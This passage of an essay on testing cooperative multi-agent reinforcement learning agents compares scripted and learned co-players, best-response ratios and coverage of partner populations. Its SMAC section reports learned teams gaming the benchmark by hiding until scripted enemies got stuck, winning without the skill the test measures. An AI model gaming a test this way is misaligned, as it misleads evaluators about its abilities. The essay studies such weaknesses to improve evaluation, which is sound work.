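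None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues also ran a hand-designed planner, which scored 86 per cent on the kitchen tests and 95 per cent on those that depend on the partner's current behaviour. They take its high scores as a sign that the tests capture sensible behaviour. But the planner also scored 75 per cent on the memory tests, although it keeps track only of whether it is stuck, in which case it moves at random. If a planner with almost no memory can do this well, passing a memory test is poor evidence that an agent has used its memory.

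More importantly, the tests provided information that average reward did not. Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 validation partners, ten of them human proxies and ten planners with human-like flaws. Starting each practice game from a situation in recorded human play, instead of the usual opening, raised agents' test scores. But average reward stayed the same for agents trained with human proxies and fell for those trained with planners, so an evaluator who looked only at reward would have judged the method useless or harmful. Conversely, agents trained with a mixture of proxies and planners earned more reward than agents trained with proxies alone but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think the most likely reason for the extra reward is that the validation partners were a mixture of the same two types.

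Knott and colleagues first tried testing with people, but the players differed so much from one another that informative results would have required huge samples. Scripts avoid this problem, though the team had to discard situations with no single right answer. If the kitchen needs both a plate and an onion and the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either one, depending on the partner's preference. Two strangers are most likely to get in each other's way in these situations, so a test suite that omits them covers emergencies and obvious chores better than it covers coordination. Knott and colleagues suggest accepting any of several reasonable actions in such cases, and they stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

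### Shortcuts that beat one script

An agent that trains against a single script for long enough may find a flaw that the script's author never noticed. The best-documented case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learned agent controls each unit on one side, and the units have to cooperate to defeat a scripted enemy. Researchers used SMAC for years to compare learning methods, and many methods now win almost every battle.

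The enemy script is very short and orders all units to advance to the other side's starting point, attacking whatever they meet on the way. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how enemy units that meet nobody can reach that point and get stuck there. Learned teams discovered that they could hide until this happened and then kill the enemy units one by one. This wins the battle but takes little of the tactical skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

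Many researchers also misunderstood the script. SMAC described the enemy as StarCraft's built-in AI on a "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lighter version of the benchmark, doubted this and ran random agents against every difficulty level with the same random seed. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. The paper then tried removing the AI player, and concluded that the AI player had never given the enemy units any orders. Evaluators only know what rule a bot follows if someone has read the code that actually runs.

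SMAC-HARD, Deng and colleagues' extension of the SMAC benchmark, lets users write their own enemy scripts and switch between them at random. An early experiment with ten marines against eleven used one script that attacks the nearest unit and another that attacks the weakest. Two common learning methods, QMIX and MAPPO, won all or nearly all of their battles when they trained against either script alone. When the enemy chose between the two at random, the win rates fell to 36.88 and 39.38 per cent after the same amount of training. The scripts call for opposite responses. A wounded marine should retreat from an enemy that targets the nearest unit, but step forward as a decoy against one that targets the weakest, which will chase it anyway. The result shows how much harder the task becomes when agents first have to work out which enemy they are facing. It doesn't show that they fail against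 unfamiliar enemies, because they had trained on the mixture.

For a held-out test, Deng and colleagues trained four methods against the original script and ran them against the new ones. In 12 of the 23 battles, none of the four ever won. They interpret this as overfitting, but the new scripts might also be stronger. Their results for agents trained on the new scripts help separate the two explanations. The table gives QMIX's win rates against the new scripts.

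| Battle | Trained on the new scripts | Trained on the original script |
|---|---|---|
| 25 marines on each side | 78% | 0% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 68% | 0% |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 34% | 53% |

In the two marine battles, the new enemy is clearly beatable, so the score of zero suggests habits that worked only against the original script. The battle with one zealot, a unit that fights at close range, can't be used to judge overfitting, because training on the new scripts didn't help either. The original zealot turned towards whichever marine was shooting, so the marines could distract it by alternating their shots, whereas the new one picks one marine and keeps chasing it.

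The last battle had the opposite result. Stalkers are faster than zealots and can shoot from a distance, so they win by kiting, which means retreating and firing in turn. Deng and colleagues suggest that a direct attack was enough to beat the original script when it controlled three zealots, but that against five the stalkers had to learn to kite, which works on any zealot. Agents can therefore learn a general skill from a script if no simpler tactic defeats it. This pattern didn't hold for every method, though, as agents trained with HAPPO won 37 per cent of battles against three new zealots and none against four or five.

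Other researchers have since adopted the mixed scripts. *MARPO* (2025) and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use them to test new learning methods, and *SLICR* (2026) adds enemy teams that were trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen.

### Scripts that expect a particular partner

In a cooperative game, the tested agent can also act in ways the script was not written to handle. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing Hanabi agents with a held-out pool of teammates that could include hand-coded bots, but it left all such bots out of its own tests with unfamiliar teammates. It did so even though the script WTFWThat averaged 24.89 out of 25 in five-player games among copies of itself, compared with 16.80 for the paper's best learning agent.

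The reason was partly practical. None of the bots worked with the researchers' software or was written in the same programming language, so each would have needed translating, which risked new errors. The bots' reasoning was also a problem. SmartBot, for example, draws conclusions about its own cards from its teammates' moves by assuming that they also follow SmartBot's rules. With a different teammate, these conclusions can contradict one another until the bot rules out every possible identity for one of its cards. When Bard and colleagues tried it with their learning agents, SmartBot crashed in every game. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the pairs then scored zero.

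Bard and colleagues assumed that the remaining combinations would do equally badly and didn't test them. That is plausible for HatBot, which encodes its advice to all the other players as a number and sends that number through its choice of hint. A teammate who doesn't know the code can't read the advice. An evaluator can read HatBot's rule in full, but that doesn't help the tested agent, and a score of zero would show only that the agent hadn't learned this code. The private conventions of learned agents cause the same problem. Bard and colleagues recommend letting the tested agent see ten games that its future teammates play among themselves, so that it has a chance to learn their conventions.

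### Cost, and whether a test has to be realistic

A scripted bot will sometimes behave strangely in situations its author didn't expect, and covering more situations takes longer. Deng and colleagues note that decision trees, the type of script they use, need a lot of prior knowledge and go wrong in unusual cases. Lanctot and colleagues could use other people's competition entries, but they acknowledge that extending their method to another game would require a new set of hand-made bots.

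Language models have made scripts easier to write. For SMAC-HARD, one model plans a strategy for each side, another turns it into Python, and a third analyzes simulated battles and suggests changes until the win rates settle. The programs that Gemini wrote for Hennes and colleagues include comments explaining the strategy. But a script nobody has read is not much better understood than a neural network, and the evaluator still has to check that the comments match the code.

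People who favour scripts can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a diagnostic test doesn't have to be realistic. For example, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) uses a rock-paper-scissors opponent that is a short program with access to the probability a language model assigns to each move. If the model is 90 per cent likely to choose rock, the program plays paper. No real opponent has this access, but the program measures only how predictable the model is. Models with additional training to follow instructions and behave well were easier to beat than the base models, which lack that training. A more realistic opponent would have had to guess the next move, and its mistakes would have hidden part of the difference.

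This reply is convincing when an agent fails. An agent that won't step aside for a partner carrying soup has a defect, however unusual that partner may be. A pass is weaker evidence, because the agent may have found a shortcut, as the StarCraft teams did, or the test may not have included a bot that would expose a defect. Realism also matters when an evaluator averages the results because, as in Bach or Stravinsky, the average depends on the mix of co-players. The average return in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark weights all 43 bots equally, so the bot that always plays rock counts as much as Greenberg.

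## What does a learned co-player add, and what does its opacity cost?

A script contains only the behaviour its author thought of, so scripted partners tend to be very regular, such as a specialist that never changes its job, a planner that always takes the shortest route, or a bot that moves at random. The partners an agent meets in deployment are often only partly competent, and their mistakes follow no simple rule. Reinforcement learning can produce partners like this without anyone specifying their mistakes in advance.

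### Varied, imperfect and plentiful partners

Early checkpoints are an easy source of less skilled partners. For each partner in ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues add an earlier checkpoint. The partner's best response scores about half as much with this checkpoint as with the finished version.

A designer can also give each partner a different flaw. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise a partner for coming near a chosen state of the game, such as a spot in an Overcooked kitchen. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it learns a detour. The network receives the penalised states as an input, so a single network can play many partners. Penalising some states, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, and the method learns to choose those less often. Kang and colleagues train their agents with these partners. In the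 Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents scored 168 with agents from other runs, but only 38 when these partners were left out of training. An evaluator could make test co-players in the same way, as long as the tested agents hadn't trained with similar ones.

Learning also helps in games that are too complex to script well. In a team game such as football, a designer can reward goals and passes without knowing how to script good positioning. A learned policy can also work from the same limited view as the tested agent, unlike the DuoCook bot, which has direct access to the simulator.

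Making new learned co-players takes little human labour. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained ten held-out cooks, each on a different, randomly altered reward, and 25 for a larger test. Training can still take a lot of computing time. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 policies for Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Each took up to nine hours on one graphics processor, for a total of up to 1,584 hours. They used 22 versions of the training code and discarded 11 because the resulting agents played too poorly even with their own training partners.

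### Which player failed?

If an agent does badly with a scripted bot, the evaluator can read the bot's rule to find out whether the bot caused the failure, as SmartBot did when it crashed in Hanabi. A learned co-player has no such rule to check, and it is also playing with an unfamiliar partner. Ni and colleagues explain that agents that train together adapt to each other and jointly determine which situations come up in training. Replacing one of them changes those situations for both players. Neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so the co-player may malfunction while the evaluator is using it to test another agent.

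In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well on its own. They point out that a low return doesn't show which of the two occurred. To tell them apart, an evaluator also needs to know how each player does with other partners.

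Results from Kang and colleagues illustrate why. The table gives average returns in two games. In Spread, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different destinations. In Forced Coordination, an Overcooked kitchen, one cook must pass ingredients across a counter to the other. "Own" means agents from the same training run, and "other" means agents from separate runs of the same method.

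| Training method | Spread, own | Spread, other | Kitchen, own | Kitchen, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 990 | 77 | 200 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 128 | 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 | 38 | 43 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 193 | 160 |

Suppose a tested agent earns 30 in the kitchen with a self-play cook. That cook can earn 200 with its training partner, but a typical stranger trained by the same method earns only 10 with it, so 30 is a relatively good score. If the agent earns 30 with a cook from the maximum-entropy population, a method that rewards a group of partners for varied behaviour, the cook's own limitations are a likely explanation, because it earns only about 40 with anyone from its own method, including its training partner. A score of 30 with a state-blocking cook, which earns 160 with strangers, would be much stronger evidence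 of a fault in the tested agent.

The gap between the two kinds of score can also be misleading, because an agent that plays poorly with everyone has a small gap too. In the kitchen, the gap is only 5 points for the maximum-entropy agents and 33 for the state-blocking agents, although the state-blocking agents earn almost four times as much with strangers.

### What the best-response ratio can and can't attribute

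Suppose the tested agent earns 40 with each of two partners, and the best response would earn 50 with the first and 200 with the second.

| Co-player | Tested agent | Best response | Ratio | Points missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 50 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Second | 40 | 200 | 0.2 | 160 |

An evaluator who looked only at returns would see no difference between the two partners. The ratio shows that the agent did almost as well as possible with the first but missed most of the available reward with the second. It also shows that the second partner can take part in a game that scores 200 points, so the low score isn't due to the partner being bad at cooking.

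But the ratio doesn't show that the tested agent made a mistake a stranger could have avoided. The second partner might work well with anyone who stays out of its way, which the tested agent should then have done. Or it might leave onions on one particular counter and wait for someone who knows to look there. The best response checks that counter because it is defined for that one partner. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator could pair other competent strangers with the same partner. If they earn about 150, the tested agent is probably at fault, but if they also earn about 40, the partner is probably hard for any newcomer to work with.

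We can calculate how much a newcomer must lose in a signalling game from the paper by Ni and colleagues. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. He then learns the number. Suppose Alice uses a fixed code with a different letter for each number, and every such code is equally likely. A Bob who trained with her knows the code and earns 16 points.

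A stranger's best strategy is to pass when a letter is new and guess when he has seen it before. On average, 3.96 of the four letters appear in 16 rounds, so passing on each new one leaves about 12.04 points. He can also work out the last letter's meaning by elimination, which adds about 0.96. His expected total is therefore 13 out of 16, a ratio of 0.81, even though he has played as well as anyone could without knowing the code. With fewer rounds his ratio would be lower, because learning the code would take up more of the game. A ratio below 1 can therefore include a loss that no stranger could avoid, and the size of this loss differs between co-players.

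### When the best response is badly trained

Because evaluators have to use a trained approximation of the best response, the ratio contains an error that always goes in the same direction. Apart from sampling noise, a trained agent can't earn more than the true best response. If it earns less, the denominator is too small and the tested agent's ratio is too high. For the second partner in the example, where the tested agent earns 40 and the true maximum is 200, the result would be:

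| Return of the trained "best response" | Reported ratio |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1.33 |

At 50, the second partner looks exactly like the first, and the evaluation does not show the 160 missing points. The error is likely to be worst for co-players that are hard to learn to play with, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to test. A ratio above 1 at least shows that the approximation is poor, but 0.80 looks like an ordinary good result.

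Wang and colleagues train each partner and its approximate best response at the same time, each with its own reward. Ni and colleagues similarly use the score of the agent that trained with a partner as the upper bound for all other agents. That agent knows the partner's conventions but may not have found the best way to play with the partner, so its score may not be a true maximum. In the kitchen results above, fictitious co-play agents averaged 128 with agents from their own run and 140 with agents from other runs, although this difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

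Melting Pot 2.0 provides more direct evidence. Its exploiters are agents that learn directly in a test scenario. They trained for a billion steps, as long as the evaluated agents had trained in the ordinary game. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter still did no better than an agent that acted at random. These scenarios include four in cooking games, three in the team-combat game King of the Hill, and five in a repeated version of Running with Scissors.

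In the five Running with Scissors scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues replaced the failed exploiters, which were trained with the algorithm ACB, with exploiters trained with another algorithm, OPRE, which achieved strong results against the same co-players. A ratio based on the first exploiter would have been far too favorable. Yet ACB had the best average score of the three algorithms in the overall benchmark, and OPRE had the worst, so an evaluator can't rely on the strongest algorithm to find every best response. Training exploiters with several algorithms and keeping the highest return is safer, though it multiplies the compute needed.

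The other 11 scenarios are harder to interpret. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that some co-players make the task too difficult for an agent that starts out knowing nothing. Strong opponents might beat every beginner so thoroughly that it never earns the rewards it needs to learn from. But in some scenarios, it may be impossible to do much better than random. We can't tell which is true from the exploiter's score alone, so we also can't tell whether another agent that scores near random has done badly or about as well as possible.

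In one Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random agent did better than all the others, so it defined the top of Melting Pot's scale, which runs from the worst agent to the best. The co-players were competent cooks, and Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered with them. The trained agents clearly failed to detect that they were in the way. But the cooks may also have been poor at working around a partner that tried to help, since they were competent only when nobody disturbed them. An evaluator would need to see how the cooks perform with an active partner they trained with before attributing the whole loss to the tested agents.

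The same scale gave misleading results in Coins, a two-player game in which a player loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Players who take every available coin usually earn around zero, while players who cooperate can earn a lot. The random agent got a large negative return. Suppose it earned −200, the best agent earned 10, and the agent under evaluation earned 0. The evaluated agent would be 200/210 of the way from the worst return to the best, a score of about 0.95. All the trained agents in Coins appeared strong for this reason, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

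### Rival algorithms as co-players

Researchers who propose a new training method usually train several competing methods for comparison, and they can use the resulting agents as co-players at almost no extra cost. In this form of cross-play, the partners come from a different algorithm, not just a different run. If algorithm A produces pairs of agents (A₁, A₂) and algorithm B produces pairs (B₁, B₂), Ni and colleagues define the score as

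E[ (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / 2 ]

where J is the pair's return and E is the average over training runs. Each algorithm takes each seat once, because the seats may involve different work, as in the kitchen where one cook passes ingredients to the other.

Kang and colleagues paired each of six methods with partners from the other five, and their own method had the highest average in both games. Such an average depends on which methods the researchers include. Suppose method X earns 150 with partners from a population method and 30 with self-play partners, while method Y earns 100 with both. With one partner method of each kind, Y leads by 100 to 90. If the researchers add two more population methods whose agents behave much like the first, X leads by 120 to 100.

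The choice of partners often depends on what researchers have available. Kang and colleagues compare their agents with a seventh method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, but couldn't use its agents as partners because they read the game state in an incompatible format. The study also leaves each method's own agents out of its average, so no two methods have exactly the same partners. This probably puts the study's own method, state-blocking, at a disadvantage in Spread, because only its rivals' averages include games with state-blocking agents, which cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. Wang and colleagues also object that a rival method's agents may resemble the partners a tested agent trained with.

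A fixed test population gives every method the same partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) uses a one-sided test with 40 partners, trained by four self-play algorithms that weren't designed for coordinating with strangers. These partners probably have rigid private conventions, so the tested agent has to do nearly all the adapting. The test may therefore be a poor measure of how well the agent works with partners that also try to adapt.

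Using different implementations of one algorithm may add less variety than expected. Wolski and colleagues kept 11 implementations of other-play, which differed in network design and in details such as how the learning rate changed. Agents scored 4.89 on average with agents from the same implementation and 4.85 with agents from other implementations, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. An evaluator who only wants to know how well agents from separate teams would work together may not need several implementations, at least for this algorithm in Yokai. The result doesn't extend to partners trained with a different algorithm.

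Weak training runs can also distort these averages. In one version, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If all eight play one another, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one weak agent. An evaluator could mistake a few failed runs for a general inability to cooperate. Discarding weak agents prevents this mistake, but it also removes unskilled partners that the tested agent might meet after deployment.

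### Describing and auditing a learned co-player

Recent work offers several ways to describe what learned agents do. These methods can help an evaluator find where a game went wrong, but most of them reveal much less about why.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a method that turns the record of an episode into a diagram of tasks, with arrows showing which tasks came before others and labels showing which agents completed each one. The method uses many such diagrams to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. For example, an answer might be that task A must be complete before two agents can finish task C, and that task B may also be needed, where "may" means that the records don't establish the order. In two user studies, these diagrams and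 answers helped people answer questions about the agents' behaviour more accurately.

An evaluator could make one set of diagrams for a co-player with its training partner and another with the tested agent. If the co-player stopped fetching plates in the second set, that would be a useful lead. But the diagrams only summarise past episodes, and the conditions in the answers come from a list of features chosen with knowledge of the game. If the co-player reacts to something outside that list, such as the direction its partner is facing, the explanation will omit it.

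Language models can make such records easier to read. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that logs each agent's actions, estimated values and task events, picks out important decisions and writes a short account of them. The system found about 5 to 12 key moments per episode in three games. Each account comes with the underlying record, so a reader can check that the events took place, though this doesn't confirm that the stated reason for a decision is correct.

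An evaluator can also measure influence. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses agents' policies, but not the reward, to estimate how much one agent affects its co-players' decisions. This could show whether a co-player responds to the tested agent at all. However, a cook who blocks a doorway also has a large influence on the other cook, so the evaluator still has to check whether the influence helps.

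Ni and colleagues compared decisions directly by measuring how often each method chose the same action as the agent that had trained with the partner. Their own method matched that agent more often than every competitor except CBPR, yet it scored higher on average than CBPR. Several actions may be equally good at a given moment, and some mistakes lower the score far more than others, so agreement with that agent is only a rough guide to which player made a damaging mistake.

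Gross and colleagues look for signs of a coming failure in the agents' internal Q-values, which are a network's estimates of the total reward it will collect after each possible action. Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates, so if one estimate is 100 and another is 20, at least one is wrong. The audit flags starting positions where the gap between the agents' estimates is unusually large. In a game where one agent has to tell another where to go, 5 per cent of randomly chosen starts led to failure, defined as a return below a low threshold, compared with about 11 per cent of flagged starts.

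The audit didn't work everywhere. In one version of a three-agent game, flagged starts failed less often than random ones, and in a game about fighting zombies the two failure rates didn't differ significantly. Starting positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in return there, so there was little for the audit to detect. The audit also requires access to the agents' internal estimates, which another company might not provide, and it misses problems that arise later in the episode.

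A more basic difficulty is that Gross and colleagues audited agents that had trained together, whereas a held-out co-player's Q-values describe the reward it learned to expect with its own training partners. In the ten-lever game, an agent that always pulls the fourth lever and one that always pulls the seventh would both predict a reward of 1 point. The audit would find no gap between their predictions, but together they would earn nothing.

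## How much of the space of plausible partners can a test population cover?

A test population has to stand in for all the partners that an agent might meet. Its coverage can mean that the co-players behave in visibly different ways, that the tested agent has to act differently to succeed with each of them, or that they resemble the partners the agent will meet in use, in about the same proportions.

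Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* with a game in which two players earn a reward only if they go to the same landmark, A or B. In one group of partners, each takes a different winding route to A. In another, all walk straight to a landmark, but some choose A and others choose B. An agent can do perfectly with everyone in the first group by going to A, so Rahman, Fosong and colleagues call the differences between their routes superficial, even though they make that group look more varied.

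Superficial variety among partners weakens a test as well as training. Suppose an agent succeeds by going to the same landmark as its partner. If nine partners take different routes to landmark A and one goes to landmark B, an agent that always goes to A succeeds in 90 per cent of games without ever looking at its partner. If five partners go to each landmark, the same agent succeeds in only half the games.

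The most important property of a test population is the variety of responses it requires from the agent, because an evaluator can correct the proportions of partners later by reweighting the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds with partners that go to A and always fails with partners that go to B. If 70 per cent of real partners go to A, the evaluator can calculate an expected success rate of 70 per cent from any test that included both kinds of partner. But if no test partner went to B, reweighting can't reveal the failure.

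Varied behaviour still has some value, because an agent must recognise what kind of partner it has before it can respond. A partner that sets off towards A and then turns to B is harder to read than one that walks straight to B, even though both call for the same response. A population with one straightforward partner per response would test whether the agent knows each response but hardly test whether it can tell which one to use.

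An evaluator also has to decide which partners count as plausible. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues use a rule that Peter Stone and others proposed in 2010, under which a partner is feasible if at least one policy can earn more than an expert-set threshold with it. A lower threshold admits more partners. The rule excludes partners that no policy could work with, but it admits a partner that works with one particular policy and deliberately fails with all others.

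Researchers disagree about whether to include such self-sabotaging partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) argue against excluding them in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, since real teammates may behave this way. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues discourage sabotage by keeping the game's own reward in every partner's training.

### Minimum coverage sets

Rahman, Cui and Stone also define full coverage exactly. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner in a game. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any one policy would leave some partner without a best response. By this standard, a test population covers every required response if each policy in the minimum coverage set is the best response to at least one partner in the population.

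The minimum coverage set is easy to list in a small game. When two players score by arriving at the same corner of a grid, the set has four policies, one for each corner. In a version of Level-Based Foraging where two players must collect three objects together, it has six, one for each order of collection.

A larger game has infinitely many possible partners, so nobody can go through them one by one. If the game has a finite number of states and actions, the policies that never choose at random form a finite coverage set, but that set can still be enormous. An agent with six possible actions in each of 20 situations has about 3.7 quadrillion such policies, even if it ignores everything that happened earlier. Researchers therefore search for only part of the set.

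The search can miss competent partners. Several methods, including BRDiv from the 2022 paper, train pairs of policies that do well together but badly with members of other pairs. Rahman, Cui and Stone tried such methods on a version of the corner game in which some mismatched choices also earn a reward. The table gives the reward for each combination of corners.

| Agent's corner | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
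|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

All four corners belong in the minimum coverage set. Suppose a method trains four pairs, and its score is the sum of what each pair earns together minus α times the total from the twelve mismatched pairings. With one pair at each corner, the score is 36 − 48α. With two pairs at A and two at B, it is 40 − 40α, which is higher for every α ≥ 0. Maximizing the score therefore produces duplicates and leaves out C and D. Rahman, Cui and Stone show that no fixed weight makes BRDiv or a similar method, LIPO, find all four corners in this game.

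Their own method, L-BRDiv, adds the condition that each policy must earn at least slightly more with its intended partner than with any other, and the same must hold for each partner. Duplicates break this condition, because a policy at A earns 10 with either copy. C and D satisfy it, because a policy at C earns 8 with its own partner and at most 6 with the others. L-BRDiv found all four corners. In Level-Based Foraging, it found five of the six orders in three runs and four in the remaining run, which was more than the other methods found. The user also has to choose the number of pairs in advance, and choosing fewer than the size of the minimum coverage set guarantees incomplete coverage.

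### How ZSC-Eval selects partners

Wang and colleagues use the same idea to choose a test population from a large pool of learned candidates. Their procedure has five main steps:

1. Draw random weights for a few game events, such as picking up a plate. The partner's reward is r + w₁φ₁ + … + wₘφₘ, where r is the game's own reward, φⱼ is 1 if event j has just occurred and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that event. Limits on the size and number of the weights keep out very strange partners.
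2. Train the partner on this reward together with a second agent that receives only the game's own reward. Keep the second agent as the partner's approximate best response.
3. Let the pair play, and count how often the best response brings about each event. The average counts form a vector, θ.
4. Measure the similarity of every two best responses i and j as Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, which means multiplying their counts event by event and adding up the results.
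5. Choose the group of partners whose similarity matrix K has the largest determinant.

For two best responses, the determinant is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂², which is small if they do much the same things. Suppose there are only two events, handling plates and filling pots. A best response that only handles plates has the vector (1, 0), one that does some of both has (0.8, 0.6), and one that only fills pots has (0, 1).

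| Pair of best responses | Similarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Plates only, and both | 0.8 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Both, and pots only | 0.6 | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 |
| Plates only, and pots only | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator who wanted two partners would therefore choose the ones that call for only plates and only pots. A real pool has too many possible groups to check them all. For example, 12 partners can be chosen from 60 in about 1.4 trillion ways. ZSC-Eval instead draws many groups at random, with probability proportional to the determinant, and keeps the best one. In the small example, each draw has a 50 per cent chance of picking the most varied pair.

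Wang and colleagues also tried selecting partners by the partners' own event counts instead of their best responses' event counts. For the same number of partners, this produced a less varied set of best responses, as the landmarks example would suggest.

However, event counts can miss differences between conventions. In Level-Based Foraging, all six best responses collect the same three objects, so each has the vector (1, 1, 1), and the determinant for any two of them is 0. The procedure would therefore treat six different conventions as one. The determinant is also 0 for any group of three responses when the list has only two events, however different the responses are.

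Frequent events also carry more weight. If the plates-only response handled twice as many plates, its determinant with the mixed response would rise from 0.36 to 1.44, although it would still handle only plates. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, a 2026 paper that follows ZSC-Eval's procedure, reduces this problem by dividing each count by the highest count for that event in the pool.

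### Skilled partners and demanding games

A population that covers many responses may still cover too narrow a range of skill. ZSC-Eval therefore includes earlier, weaker checkpoints of its partners. Wang and colleagues found lower best-response ratios with expert test partners, which they defined as those with above-median self-play scores. Training with a larger population also helped less with these partners.

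Wang and colleagues suggest that the training populations contained too few different kinds of expert. Another possible reason is that a weak partner contributes little, so the best response may be to do nearly everything alone, which most trained cooks can do. An expert can contribute more, but only if its partner adapts to how it works. In either case, a test with mostly weak partners would overstate how well the trained cooks cooperate.

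The game also limits what a population can test. In two of the most common Overcooked kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the algorithms scored similarly and even plain self-play did well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how few strategies these kitchens require. They added kitchens in which the cooks pass ingredients in both directions or share a narrow corridor, and the differences between algorithms were larger there. Adding recipes to the old kitchens had a similar effect.

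But Forced Coordination can be hard with other populations. The self-play cooks that Kang and colleagues trained for that kitchen did well with their training partners but scored very low with cooks from other runs. The two studies trained their agents differently, so the choice of partners may not fully explain the contrast. Even so, a kitchen that seems too simple with one test population may reveal large differences with another.

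### What scripts and learned populations miss

A scripted population contains only the behaviours its author thought of, but in the corner game with unequal rewards these covered every response. Rahman, Cui and Stone tested their agents with 15 handwritten partners, including one for each corner, so the test covered C and D even though BRDiv and LIPO had failed to find both.

The 15 scripts still call for only four responses, and the best response can be to go to a corner that the partner never visits. For example, one script heads for whichever of A and B is nearer to its starting position. If it reaches each of them half the time, and the tested agent can't tell which it will choose, going to A or B earns 5 on average, while going to C or D earns 6 every time.

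Listing the four corners of a grid takes no special expertise, but Rahman, Fosong and colleagues point out that in more realistic problems, the expert knowledge needed to write a full set of partners is often unavailable or hard to put into words.

The partners that a learned population covers depend on its rewards, training algorithm and random seeds. Changing only the seed is easy, but how much variety this produces depends on the game. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) obtained several incompatible conventions in two simple games by varying the seed alone, and checked the incompatibility by pairing the agents with one another. In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues found that the self-play pools they compared were similar.

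Training partners with rewards for particular events can produce a wider range of partners than changing the seed, but someone has to list the events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes thorough knowledge of the game and that no list is likely to be complete, although their rankings of algorithms came close to those from human partners. The list determines which learned partners can be candidates, so selecting more thoroughly among the candidates can't recover partners that the list excludes.

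*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* shows how many plausible partners a test population can leave out. It defines nine preferences for the cooking game Burrito, each positive or negative, which allows 512 combinations. But the paper sorts the preferences into three groups of three and varies only one group at a time, so it has only 24 candidate partners. For example, none of them combines a particular dislike of washing plates with a particular liking for rice, because those preferences are in different groups.

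For Overcooked, the paper uses the Counter Circuit kitchen, where the cooks walk around a long central counter. Wang and colleagues cite passing onions across this counter as an advanced technique. But the event list gives zero weight to putting things on a counter or picking them up from it. Some partners may still learn to pass onions because it helps them deliver soup, but no candidate has a special preference for or against it. The 12 test partners could therefore all treat the counter much the same way.

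A puppet can have both kinds of gap, because a person writes the rule for switching between behaviours and training produces the behaviours themselves. Combining scripts with learned partners improves coverage only if their gaps differ. For example, a designer who thinks of a kitchen as a list of jobs may write one script for each job and then train one learned partner with a reward for each job. Neither set will include a partner that is unusual in where it leaves the onions.

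### Partners that adapt

In the corner games, Rahman, Cui and Stone hid each player's moves from the other, so no partner could react to the tested agent's moves. Real partners often react, which makes the range of required responses much larger. ConventionPlay builds its test population in two layers to include adaptive partners.

The base layer consists of hard-coded partners that each follow one convention. Sriraman and colleagues define two policies as sharing a convention if their score as a pair is close to or above the lower of their two self-play scores. The policies belong to different conventions if pairing them lowers the score by more than a certain amount. The other layer consists of learned partners, each trained as a best response to some of the hard-coded ones, so each can follow several conventions but not all of them.

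For example, suppose a partner can go to a landmark worth 4 points or one worth 10, and starts towards the one worth 4. An agent that follows earns 4. An agent that goes to the other landmark and waits to see whether the partner changes direction can earn 10. Testing with a partner that always goes to the landmark worth 4 would not reveal the second agent's advantage, because no agent can earn more than 4 with that partner.

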